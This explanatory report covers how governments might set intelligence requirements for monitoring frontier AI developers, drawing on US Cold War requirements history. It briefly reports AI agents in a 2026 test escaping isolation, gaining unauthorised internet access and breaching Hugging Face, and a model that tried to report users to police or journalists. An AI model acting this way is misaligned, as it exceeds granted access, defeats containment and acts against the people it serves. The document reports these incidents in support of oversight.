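# Intelligence Requirements for State Monitoring of Frontier AI Development

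## What an intelligence requirement is, and why governments need them for AI developers

An intelligence requirement is a written statement of something a government needs to know, tied to a decision it may have to take. The term comes from the intelligence services. The FBI's *The Intelligence Cycle* defines requirements as "identified information needs". In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence, who gives the country's 18 intelligence organisations their strategic direction, sets requirements on the president's guidance. Governments have long kept lists of requirements to direct collectors and analysts towards foreign armies and weapons programmes; the Key Intelligence Questions of the 1970s and today's National Intelligence Priorities Framework are two American versions. More recently, several governments have begun to watch frontier developers, the few companies and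 state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability at the time.

An intelligence requirement differs from a topic because it is tied to a decision. "Chinese AI", for example, is a topic. The question "Will a Chinese developer have, within a year, a model that matches the best American one at finding flaws in software?" becomes a requirement when an official has to act on the answer, for instance by deciding how quickly government departments must repair their own systems.

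A requirement's priority is its rank, which determines its share of staff, money and attention. An indicator is an observable fact whose presence or size makes one answer to the requirement more likely than another. Collection means obtaining the information by any lawful channel, including company reports, testing, inspection, open sources and intelligence agencies. American intelligence officials use "collection" more narrowly. The ODNI page *What is Intelligence?* lists six collection disciplines: intercepted signals, imagery, technical measurement, human sources, open sources and geospatial analysis. The list suits a foreign target, but it omits company questionnaires and tests that government engineers run on a model with the company's consent, which are the obvious places to start with a domestic developer.

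### From a minister's question to an answer

ODNI divides intelligence work into direction, collection, processing, exploitation (extracting usable content from raw material) and dissemination. Agencies count the steps differently, but all describe a loop that starts and ends with the decision-maker.

Suppose a developer tells a government that it will release a new model in 30 days. The responsible minister can ask the company to wait but cannot order it to. The American position is close to this. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and the order authorises no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A delay costs the company sales, and if a minister asks for one without good grounds, the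 company will probably be less receptive next time.

She first asks whether the model is safe. No test result could settle that, so her staff instead ask whether the model enables a person without specialist training to break into a water company's control systems when models already on sale do not. The comparison matters because delaying the model gains little if an equally good tool is already on the market.

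The question then has to compete with others. According to an account published by GPO, the US government's publisher, the consumer of intelligence states a need, and committees rank it against other needs and assign the validated requirement to the agencies that collect intelligence. Because only thirty days remain, this question enters as an ad hoc requirement, which is added at once for an urgent need, whereas a standing requirement stays on the list until review. It goes near the top and delays other work. For example, the testers who take it on may put off a study of foreign models by a month.

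Officials first ask the company for its own test results. Government testers also run the model in a simulated water plant, while other officials read published evaluations of rival models and check recent break-ins for signs of similar tools. They have agreed beforehand on two indicators: the share of attempts in which the model gets from an ordinary office computer to the pump controls without human help, and how much further novices get with this model than with one already on sale. If the share is high but novices get no further with the new model, it would be dangerous, but the case for delay would be weak because the model already on sale poses a similar danger.

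Next, staff discard the runs in which the simulation crashed and convert the rest into comparable figures. Analysts then write a page for the minister. They judge, with moderate confidence, that the answer is probably yes for older control systems, and they report that the company's safeguards stopped most but not all attempts. The minister needs that page on day twenty, and by day thirty-one it is too late to be useful.

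She reads it and asks how long the water companies would need to repair the older systems. Her question is a new requirement, and the answer determines how long a delay she asks for. The FBI describes movement between the steps as fluid, with a finding at one step sending people back to an earlier one. According to the GPO account, collectors report to the customer and to the all-source analyst (who compares material from every channel) at the same time, so a minister may see an alarming test score before anyone has assessed it.

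### The 2021 proposal and the assumption behind it

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early and full case for this kind of monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that convening experts now and then was too slow a way for governments to learn about AI, and they proposed a permanent monitoring capacity inside government. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing to measure it over time to detect changes.

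Whittlestone and Clark modelled their proposal on work like the 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. They wanted such audits to run continuously. They also wanted officials to count research papers, follow scores on standard tests, and track who was using large amounts of computing power, as an early sign of who would soon build highly capable systems. They recognised that the scheme could fail if a government funded a "measurement body" with no connection to policymakers, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each answering a clear policy need for named officials. A policy need defined this way is very nearly an intelligence requirement tied to a decision, though they did not use the term.

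The plan relied mostly on publicly available information. According to a footnote, governments would analyse commercially available systems and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets. The plan made some allowance for classified data and for confidential exchanges with industry about security threats. Limiting access this way was sensible as long as the products on sale were a fair guide to the state of the art.

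Published papers and public test scores are a poorer guide now, because developers use their strongest systems themselves before they sell them. This is called internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, often before or without public release. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on one such use, AI research automation, in which AI systems design, build and test new AI systems. According to the paper, much of the data on this exists only within the companies. By Anthropic's own figures, which the paper cites, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in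 August. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, but an official who relied on paper counts and public test scores could not have seen either change.

Internal use can also do harm directly, before a developer has a product to release. In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working on the company's own cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access they were not meant to have, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

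Companies publish a good deal voluntarily, but the public record is skewed, which is a worse problem than its gaps. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models, whose developers had not disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. Someone relying on public documents therefore learns most about the companies that test and disclose most, and may mistake them for the most dangerous.

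In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the lawyers Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose that the US government survey developers every quarter, including about models that no customer has seen, because developers may not always disclose what their internally used models can do. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on internal research automation. Jack Clark co-wrote that paper, five years after he disclaimed any special access to company information. His position shifted after the evidence did, but it has not fully reversed, since a report on the share of automated work reveals much less than a model's design would.

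### Three relations between a state and a developer

What a government can find out about an AI developer, and how, depends on its relationship to that developer. It can oversee a domestic developer, observe a foreign one, or protect a developer from foreign theft.

An overseer has legal authority to ask, test and inspect, and to compel answers where the legislature allows. The minister with thirty days is an overseer, though a weak one. Because the developer knows what the government is asking and can shape the reply, an overseer's typical worry is an answer that is true but incomplete. Timing also matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should act early because they could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI development without being able to tell when they had lost it. Even someone who doubts the case for restraint can accept that an overseer needs its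 answers while there is still something to decide.

An observer usually has no such hold and must work from the outside. Some of this work is ordinary testing. In September 2025 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Egan and colleagues report that it found DeepSeek's models cost more to use, were more vulnerable to certain attacks, and advanced Chinese Communist Party narratives. Such tests cover only models the tester can access, so observers must rely on indirect indicators for the rest. Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, which could make it hard for a state to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. On that reasoning, it would be useful to know if several prominent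 scientists stopped publishing in the same year. This indicator would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research.

A government protecting a domestic developer needs to know who is trying to steal the developer's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. A thief who copies the weights avoids the expense of training. The company wants to know about such threats as much as the government does, but companies are not among the customers of American intelligence. ODNI, citing the National Security Act, lists those customers as the president, the National Security Council, department heads, senior military commanders and Congress. An official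 therefore has to decide whether the government may warn the firm under attack.

The relations overlap and sometimes conflict. CAISI works in all of them, since it tests American models, studies Chinese ones, and has the task of developing standards for highly secure AI data centres. A firm that admits a security weakness to the protector may fear that the overseer will punish it. A government that gathers every domestic developer's secrets also becomes a better target for thieves. Some requirements involve two relations at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect their survey to help the government judge how far the United States is ahead of its adversaries, which depends on the progress of both sides. As overseer, the government can ask American developers about their progress, but as observer it has to estimate its adversaries' progress, with a much wider margin of error.

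Most governments have no frontier developer at home and can only observe, though a developer's consent or their own market power can help them learn more. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has had early access to flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law, can question foreign developers because they want to sell in Europe.

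### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Governments had built the measurement bodies proposed in 2021 but given them only weak access to information. Egan and colleagues found that in November 2025 the US government still relied largely on what companies chose to share. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements in 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and routinely gave it early access, but it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared. Some laws require developers to report, but Chan and colleagues judge that these laws either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

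In August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The timing seems to support Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that governments without monitoring would be surprised and then make rules in a hurry, but surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because the order behind the framework dates from 2 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check which questions the tests were supposed to answer.

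In the autumn the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older name. It was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, since a testing body closer to a decision-maker is more useful to him and easier for him to pressure.

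The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, proposed a stronger scheme. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. MeriTalk notes that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If officials waited until a model arrived to decide what they needed to know, they would lose part of the evaluation period before testing began.

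## How governments have set intelligence requirements since 1945

The United States has tried several ways of deciding in advance what its intelligence agencies should find out. The resulting lists have ranged from a few dozen questions to a table with almost 10,000 entries. The Key Intelligence Questions (KIQs), which William Colby introduced in 1974, are the best documented, because the CIA has declassified many of the working papers and a Senate committee examined the results soon afterwards.

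### Objectives and a matrix

In the early Cold War the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who ran the CIA and had the task of coordinating the other agencies, issued lists of national intelligence objectives. A shorter list of the most urgent ones, the Priority National Intelligence Objectives, dealt mainly with the Soviet bloc. A board of agency heads reviewed the director's lists, but the objectives were broad, and each department wrote its own detailed requirements under them.

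By the mid-1970s the director's list had become a table. According to the Senate Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the director rated 83 topics for each of 120 countries every year on a scale from 1 to 7, which makes 9,960 ratings. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept its own list of nearly 200 issues by country, on a scale from 1 to 8. The State Department had no formal list and sent requests to its embassies as needs arose.

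The director could not make the departments follow his ratings. DIA's list omitted many economic, political and sociological questions that the Pentagon thought unsuitable, so collectors under Pentagon control gave those questions no priority even when the director had ranked them high.

Money was the main reason. The director controlled only the CIA's budget, a small part of the total, and the Secretary of Defense allocated most of the rest. In 1971 President Nixon told the director, Richard Helms, to plan and review all intelligence activities and recommend a single budget, but gave him no power to enforce it. The director's recommendations were mostly sums of figures that the Defense agencies had already proposed. The director could appeal to the president, and won both appeals he made over expensive collection systems. He made only those two in five years because each one used up a good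 deal of political capital.

The director could sometimes protect a requirement by persuasion. In 1970 and 1971 the Air Force wanted to retire two ships that tracked American missile tests. The ships could also watch foreign missiles, so the director commissioned a study that called them essential, then arranged for different parts of the Defense Department to share the cost. He could not order the Air Force to keep the ships or pay for them himself. James Schlesinger, a former director, told the committee that departments responded to a director if they believed he had the president's ear.

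### Colby's questions

Colby became director in September 1973. On 30 October he sent a draft list of questions to the National Security Council Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials from the departments that used intelligence. Henry Kissinger chaired the committee. The agencies received their copies on 1 November.

Colby's memos of 9 January 1974, *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1974), gave two criteria for choosing questions. Each question had to identify a problem of major current importance to policymakers and provide a basis for measuring how well the intelligence agencies performed. He also wanted a fairly short list that covered matters on which the agencies were spending, or would probably spend, a considerable amount. That preference makes sense for someone trying to redirect a budget, but it favours established subjects,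 because a new problem with no programme has to compete with problems that already have staff and equipment.

The replies contained so many proposals that, according to Colby, accepting them all would have changed the character of the list. The Army obtained a question about terrorism against American interests. The Treasury collected suggestions from the Commerce and Agriculture departments and secured a topic on the law of the sea. The CIA also backed that topic, along with one on nuclear proliferation. The Navy obtained changes on Soviet naval power and on the attitudes of coastal states towards it. The January list had fewer questions than the October draft, but 23 were new and 38 were revisions, so it contained at least 61.

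The State Department had proposed several African items for the KIQs, but Colby gave Africa no section of its own because he wanted a short list and the director's existing table already gave nearly all of those items a low priority. He also declined a question from DIA about Americans missing in Southeast Asia. He considered it important but treated it as a continuing duty, like warning of attack, that did not need a place among the year's questions. The KIQs therefore depended on a longer standing list to cover everything else.

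A weakness of that arrangement is that the standing list can be wrong. In April 1974, less than four months after Colby's memos, army officers overthrew the government in Lisbon. Portugal's African colonies soon moved towards independence, and by 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union were backing opposing sides in Angola. Colby had left the region off his new list, citing its low rating on the old one. The omission may have done no harm, since he planned to revise the list that summer, but a low rating can go unchanged for years because nobody has had a reason to review it.

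According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's copy of the memo, the introduction to the list now called the questions "guidance", and Colby had deleted a reference to "tasking", the word for an instruction to collect something. He also left out intelligence that only a single department or a commander in the field needed. These concessions probably made the list easier for the Pentagon to accept, but they also meant that an agency could ignore a question without disobeying anyone.

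Colby still hoped the questions would influence spending. He told the president that he intended them to be the main near-term guide for collection and analysis, and that later resource decisions would take account of how well each agency answered them. He thought management had long failed to improve because the people who decided what to find out were separate from the people who allocated money, and because nobody had a system for evaluating performance.

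Colby had trouble arranging a meeting of his most important customers, the members of Kissinger's committee. His second set of papers titled *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* (1974) includes a letter of March 1974 asking for their agreement in writing, because Kissinger's schedule did not allow a meeting. The fiscal year was more than half over, and Colby had already told the agencies to start on some of the questions, in what he called a "shakedown cruise". A staff note explains that he had worded the letter to steer comments towards the next year's list. The members had seen and changed the draft list in the autumn, but they never met to decide which of their needs should take priority.

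### Measuring the answers

Colby chose 12 questions for the first test. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Process* (1974) required two reports on each question. The baseline report recorded what the agencies knew, what they wanted to know and how they expected to learn it. The performance report recorded what they had learned and what they still did not know. It also compared the results with expectations and covered the effort spent and how satisfied users were.

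National Intelligence Officers, senior officials who each covered a region or subject, prepared both reports. The agencies helped them assess what was known, and programme managers supplied data on what their organisations were collecting and producing. Agencies also had to accept responsibility for filling particular gaps.

For example, one question might be what terms an Arab government would accept for peace with Israel. The baseline might record that analysts knew the government's public position but not the smallest Israeli withdrawal it would accept. The National Security Agency (NSA) might promise to intercept more of the foreign ministry's communications, and the State Department might promise a report from its embassy. Six months later, officials would compare what they had received with what was promised. If they now knew the answer, they would remove the question. If they knew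 it for one border but not another, they would rewrite the question to cover only what was missing and put it through another round.

The test ran from 1 March to 1 September 1974, and the performance report was due on 1 October. Colby wanted to use the conclusions in his November budget recommendations to the president. The timetable was tight. Colby signed the instructions on 13 February, planned to discuss them with the agency heads on about 28 February, and wanted the baseline the next day.

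Recording what an agency knows before it starts work is useful because people's memories of what they used to know are unreliable. But a before-and-after comparison could not show that the KIQs had caused an improvement. The agencies might have learned the same things anyway, especially about subjects on which they were already spending heavily. Comparing progress on the 12 questions with progress on similar questions outside the test would have helped, but the published description of the process includes no such comparison. The declassified copy also lacks 22 pages, so outsiders cannot see how officials were supposed to quantify the gains.

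### What the Church Committee found

The Church Committee reviewed the Key Intelligence Question (KIQ) system after its first full year. About a third of the 69 KIQs for fiscal year 1975 were on Soviet foreign policy and military technology. The committee called the idea imaginative and found some benefits: policymakers could state their needs, collection managers met to plan how to answer them, and the director knew more about where the agencies were putting their effort.

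But it had trouble finding many activities that had changed because of the KIQs. The agencies' plans for answering the questions appeared nine months after the questions and mostly listed work already in progress. The KIQs covered nearly every topic, so they did little to set priorities. They also did not replace the table of ratings. The Pentagon kept its own list and added more than 1,000 Defense Key Intelligence Questions, which left collectors with another layer of requirements.

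Some agencies adjusted little to the KIQs. In fiscal year 1975, only 7 percent of reports from military attachés, the officers DIA posts to embassies, responded to KIQs, and they covered only 34 of the 69 questions. DIA objected that attachés have access to particular kinds of information and could not be expected to cover everything. That is a fair defence of the gaps in coverage, since an attaché may have little to contribute on trade or the law of the sea. But the committee also found that DIA wrote its collection requests first and matched them to the KIQs later, which attachés' limited access does not explain.

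The CIA's clandestine service had a different excuse, arguing that recruiting an agent takes so long that it could not respond to a near-term question unless it already had a source in place. This was a real constraint, and a list that changes every year suits some kinds of collection better than others. But the service had also decided not to divert effort to a KIQ unless it matched the service's own objectives. Both the service and DIA still cited the KIQs to justify their budgets.

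NSA made the only serious effort to fit its work to the KIQs. About 70 percent of its requirements for fiscal year 1975 related to KIQs, and officials could attribute about half of its operations and maintenance budget to them. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the list covered almost everything and officials could easily find a KIQ that matched existing work. Still, NSA's director, General Lew Allen, argued in meetings that the agencies should treat the KIQs as requirements, which neither DIA nor the clandestine service did.

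The evaluation was weaker than Colby had planned. The National Intelligence Officers judged how well the agencies had answered each question, but they had no staff to check the work and no way to keep their standards consistent. They took collectors' word for what they had done. The agencies also calculated costs differently, so the figures were not comparable. DIA assumed that 60 percent of the attaché budget went on collection, then multiplied that sum by the share of attaché reports that responded to KIQs to get $1.3 million. This method assumed that every report cost the same. The clandestine service multiplied estimated working hours by an average hourly cost. The State Department submitted no collection costs because it did not regard diplomats' reports as intelligence collection.

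The committee concluded that giving the director authority over resources mattered more than refining the process. Without that authority, he could at best shame an agency by pointing out its failures. The evidence supports this conclusion for DIA, which answered to the Secretary of Defense. It fits less well for the clandestine service, which was part of the CIA, the one agency whose budget the director did control. NSA also fits the argument poorly, because it responded best even though the director had no command over it. Authority over money may be necessary to move an unwilling agency, but it is clearly not sufficient, and an agency head who agrees with the list can achieve a good deal even if the director lacks that authority.

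### From topics to tiers

Under President Carter, National Intelligence Topics replaced the KIQs. Carter's Executive Order 12036 of January 1978 made a cabinet-level committee, chaired by the director, responsible for setting requirements and priorities. It also gave the director authority to approve the national intelligence budget submitted to the president. This addressed the weakness the Church Committee had found, and it changed the director's position more than any revision of the questions could have. President Reagan replaced the order in 1981.

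One drawback of moving from questions to topics was that nobody can finish a topic such as Soviet energy, whereas Colby could retire a question once the agencies had answered it. But topics suit an organisation that has to keep specialists in place for years, and departments agree on them more easily because a broad heading covers several interests at once. Abdalla (2017), in *Requirements, Priorities, and Mandates*, a doctoral thesis on the American system, discusses the KIQs and the topics together as attempts to optimise the process.

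President Clinton took a different approach in Presidential Decision Directive 35 of March 1995, which sorted priorities into tiers. Most of the directive is still secret, but public accounts describe a scale from tier 0, for warning and crisis management, to tier 4, for countries of almost no interest to the United States. Because the ranking had the president's authority, a department could not dismiss it as the intelligence director's opinion. The agencies were meant to put their resources into the higher tiers first.

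A tier works only if officials keep it small. The joint congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that as the threat from terrorism grew in the late 1990s, the government had not lowered other top-tier priorities to free resources for it. Officials can raise an item with little political difficulty, but to lower one they must tell a department that its concern matters less than before. If nobody lowers any items, the top tier fills up and collectors can no longer use it to decide which of two urgent jobs to do first.

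### The present American framework

The National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) followed in 2003, under a directive from President George W. Bush. Congress later created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI), and in 2007 the Office of the DNI (ODNI) replaced the original July 2003 rules with *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. In *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence.

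The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, which ODNI issued in January 2021. Department heads, agency heads and senior intelligence managers propose priorities. For each topic, a senior official called the Intelligence Topic Expert settles competing proposals and makes recommendations to the DNI. The president and the national security adviser decide the top tier. Only the DNI can change a priority, whether after a routine review, on White House instructions, or ad hoc when a new problem appears.

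Agencies then label their collection requirements and programmes of analysis with a common set of codes. A central library holds the reports they produce, and ODNI uses it to track how much they have done on each priority. The DNI reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded to the priorities. The DNI therefore has much better records than Colby had, when each agency counted costs in its own way. But the records depend on people assigning the codes properly, and an agency can still decide what it wants to collect and look for a suitable code afterwards, as DIA did with the KIQs.

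The legal authority to set requirements has changed more than the paperwork. Colby had to delete the word "tasking", whereas the directive gives the DNI power to set requirements, direct collection and resolve conflicts between agencies, with exceptions for presidential orders and for arrangements under which the Secretary of Defense takes control. The link between priorities and budgets remains looser. Under the directive, priorities and evaluations "shall inform" the allocation of resources, so officials must consider them but can depart from the ranking when they set budgets.

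The 2021 version added topic experts but also removed some limits. The previous version, from 2015, cited President Obama's policy on intercepting communications, which directed officials to prefer alternatives to interception where feasible. It also required them to weigh the risks that exposure posed to foreign relations, commerce and privacy. The new text mentions only the risk that the priorities themselves might become known. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ODNI confirmed that Obama's policy remained in force but did not explain why the references were removed. The 2021 version also added a provision that lets ODNI share a version of the priorities with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

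The directive does not appear to have changed since. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the text of 7 January 2021 and noted no amendment, although it records amendments to other directives. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included Directive 204 in April 2026, but under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so a revision is possible.

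President Biden's memorandum *The President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) revoked the Bush directive that Directive 204 still cites as its authority. It required senior officials from the departments to update the president's priorities at least every two years. It also let the DNI, after consulting the national security adviser, raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time in response to an emerging threat or crisis. The time limit is a sensible way to keep the top tier from growing indefinitely, because someone has to make the case again for an item to stay there. The Trump administration may since have replaced the memorandum, but the lists of directives do not establish whether it did.

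*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the DNI, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. As DNI, he approves the country's intelligence priorities, and he is now also one of the main customers for intelligence about AI.

### When a failure begins with the priorities

Abdalla argues that a failure to warn of a surprise abroad sometimes begins in the process that ranks intelligence requirements, though politicians usually blame the agencies. On this view, the agencies provide timely warnings when someone directs them to. If a subject ranks low, few people work on it, and the resulting weak reporting looks like poor collection or analysis.

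The thesis concentrates on urgent events in places that had been a low priority. Such an event forces what Abdalla calls a "mandate shift", in which officials rapidly move the issue up the list of priorities. The new rank achieves little unless someone also releases money and staff, agencies cooperate, and officials authorise operations. A delay in any of these steps can hold up the response, even if the president has already called the matter urgent.

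Abdalla traces this sequence through three cases of popular unrest or mass violence: the riots that broke out in Bogotá in April 1948 while the US Secretary of State was attending a conference there, the 1979 revolution in Iran that removed the shah, an American ally, and the 1994 genocide organised by extremists in Rwanda. For each case, the thesis examines where the country ranked among American priorities, whether that changed, and how the agencies and policymakers responded. The Rwandan chapter also compares the genocide with the evacuation of Americans, the only one of the two to receive a mandate.

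These three case studies can show how a fault in the priorities process could have led to a failure, but not how often that happens. All three are notorious events that drew accusations against the agencies, and all began in countries that had not been near the top of the American list. Almost any surprise can look like a ranking error in hindsight, so estimating how much a low priority matters would also require cases in which a crisis broke out in an obscure country and the system handled it, and a count of the many low-priority countries where nothing happened.

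It is also hard to separate the effect of a low priority from its cause. Policymakers with little interest in a country will rank it low and may also ignore warnings about it. The comparison within Rwanda helps because the country and the moment are the same. But American leaders wanted to rescue their own citizens and were reluctant to intervene in the genocide, so the difference in mandate may reflect what they were willing to do rather than what the agencies could tell them.

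The Church Committee describes a failure to pass on analysis, which fits neither the usual accusation nor Abdalla's explanation. In April 1970 CIA analysts wrote a long memorandum on Indochina, which anyone would have ranked as a top intelligence priority. They judged that an expanded allied operation against North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia could hurt the Communists but probably would not stop them from continuing the struggle. Helms received the draft 13 days before American troops entered Cambodia, but the day before the operation began he decided not to send it to the White House.

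Witnesses disagreed about why. A member of the board that prepared such estimates thought Helms would have considered such a negative paper counterproductive. George Carver, Helms's assistant for Vietnamese affairs, blamed secrecy. Helms knew about the planned invasion but could not tell the analysts, and he may have thought that policymakers would dismiss a paper written by people who did not know about it. If Carver was right, giving the question a high priority did little good because the analysts did not know which decision their answer would inform.

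### Canada and Britain

The 2018 annual report of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians contains a rare outside review of how a government sets intelligence priorities. The Canadian Cabinet approves the priorities, and ministers pass them to their agencies through directives. Officials then break them down into more detailed Standing Intelligence Requirements. Elected ministers therefore settle the broad order of priorities but see little of the detail that determines collectors' daily work.

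The committee considered the foundations of the process solid and found most of the problems at its lower levels. It wanted the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser to lead the process more firmly and Cabinet to get a strategic overview of the detailed requirements. It also recommended better ways to coordinate and rank those requirements, and a consistent method of measuring performance and spending. More than 40 years after Colby's test, Canadian agencies had the same difficulty saying what they had spent on a priority and what that spending had achieved.

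For many years, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee drew up an annual statement of requirements and priorities for secret intelligence, which ministers approved. The committee also agrees the government's main intelligence assessments. Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, so officials who need intelligence regularly meet the agency heads responsible for providing it. Since 2010, ministers have taken a more regular part in directing intelligence work through the National Security Council, under the prime minister.

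Regular meetings might have spared Colby some of his difficulties with Kissinger's committee. The British lists are secret, though, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are shorter than the American ones or whether collectors follow them more closely. A small group that both sets the questions and agrees on the answers may also be slow to notice a question it has missed.

### Length, form and money

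Short lists tend to grow because every department that reads a draft can name something missing from it. Colby reduced the number of questions between October and January, yet the 69 on the next year's list covered almost every subject. A firm maximum would help if anyone proposing an addition also had to name the item it replaces. Even then, a government needs a longer standing list behind the short one, and someone to review the low ratings periodically. A government monitoring a few AI developers starts with fewer targets than Colby's 120 countries, but it could soon build a large table of its own by listing each company against every capability and risk.

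The choice between questions and topics depends partly on how long the work takes. A question suits a decision with a set date, and officials can drop it once they have the answer. A topic suits slow work, such as hiring specialists or cultivating a source, which changing the questions every year would disrupt. Officials can combine the two by attaching a few dated questions to each lasting topic. For instance, under a standing topic on the security of developers' models, they could ask whether a particular company can detect an attempt to copy its model, with the answer due before the government gives that company a sensitive contract.

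Tying a list of requirements to the budget gives agencies a reason to take it seriously, but also to describe whatever they already do as a response to it. DIA and the clandestine service did this with the KIQs even though Colby controlled little of the money. A closer link to the budget would make this more tempting. One safeguard is to fund new work specifically, by requiring an agency to state before the year begins what it will start, stop or do differently because of a question. Colby's baseline reports came close to this, but they only recorded the agencies' promises, and nobody outside the agencies was given the staff to check them.

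## Writing the questions from the decisions they serve

A government starting to monitor AI developers can begin with the decisions it may have to make and keep only the questions whose answers could change those decisions. Colby's criteria for choosing questions did not require anyone to name the decision an answer would affect.

### From a decision to a question

Officials first list the decisions the questions will serve. For each decision, they name the person who will make it, the legal power that person would use, and the last day acting would still make a difference. If nobody has the necessary power, the decision can stay on the list, assigned to whoever could ask the legislature for that power.

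They then ask what fact would change the decision. They can check this by writing down each possible answer and what the official would do on receiving it. Suppose the proposed question is "Can users get past this model's safeguards?" *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that many security experts consider every current model open to some form of jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards. If those experts are right, the answer is yes for every current model, and an official who acted on it would have to restrict them all. It is more useful to ask what an attacker can do after a jailbreak that he could not do with a model already on sale, because different answers lead to different actions.

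Officials can work out the deadline for a question by counting back from the date of the decision. If a minister must decide by 30 June and needs a week to consult other departments, and the testers need three weeks, testing must start by 2 June. If the developer will not hand over the model until 10 June, officials have to negotiate earlier access or ask a question that testers can answer in less time.

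Finally, officials write the question together with a rule for closing it. The rule specifies what evidence will count and who will judge it. It should also allow the result "unresolved", because analysts who have to choose between yes and no will be tempted to present weak evidence as a firm answer.

"Monitor AI progress" is a typical bad requirement. Nobody can finish it, and a collector cannot tell who wants the result. Officials can repair it in three steps:

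1. They add the decision: "Find out whether AI progress gives the Commerce Secretary a reason to restrict exports of an American model." Testers now know whom they are working for, but "progress" could still mean anything from better translation to better chip design.
2. They replace "progress" with the fact that would change the decision: "Can an American model carry out cyberattacks that foreign users cannot carry out with the models they already have?" If it cannot, restricting exports would achieve little.
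3. They add a date and a closing rule: "By 1 March, two weeks before the developer plans to release its new model, can that model break into parts of the government's test network that the best freely downloadable model cannot reach, given the same tools and number of attempts? Close as yes if it succeeds on at least five of 20 tasks that the other model always fails, as no if it succeeds on none of them, and otherwise as unresolved."

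The figure of five tasks is arbitrary, and the Commerce Secretary should agree to it before seeing any results. The finished question is also much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover biological weapons, for instance, so officials need other questions for other dangers.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic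 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

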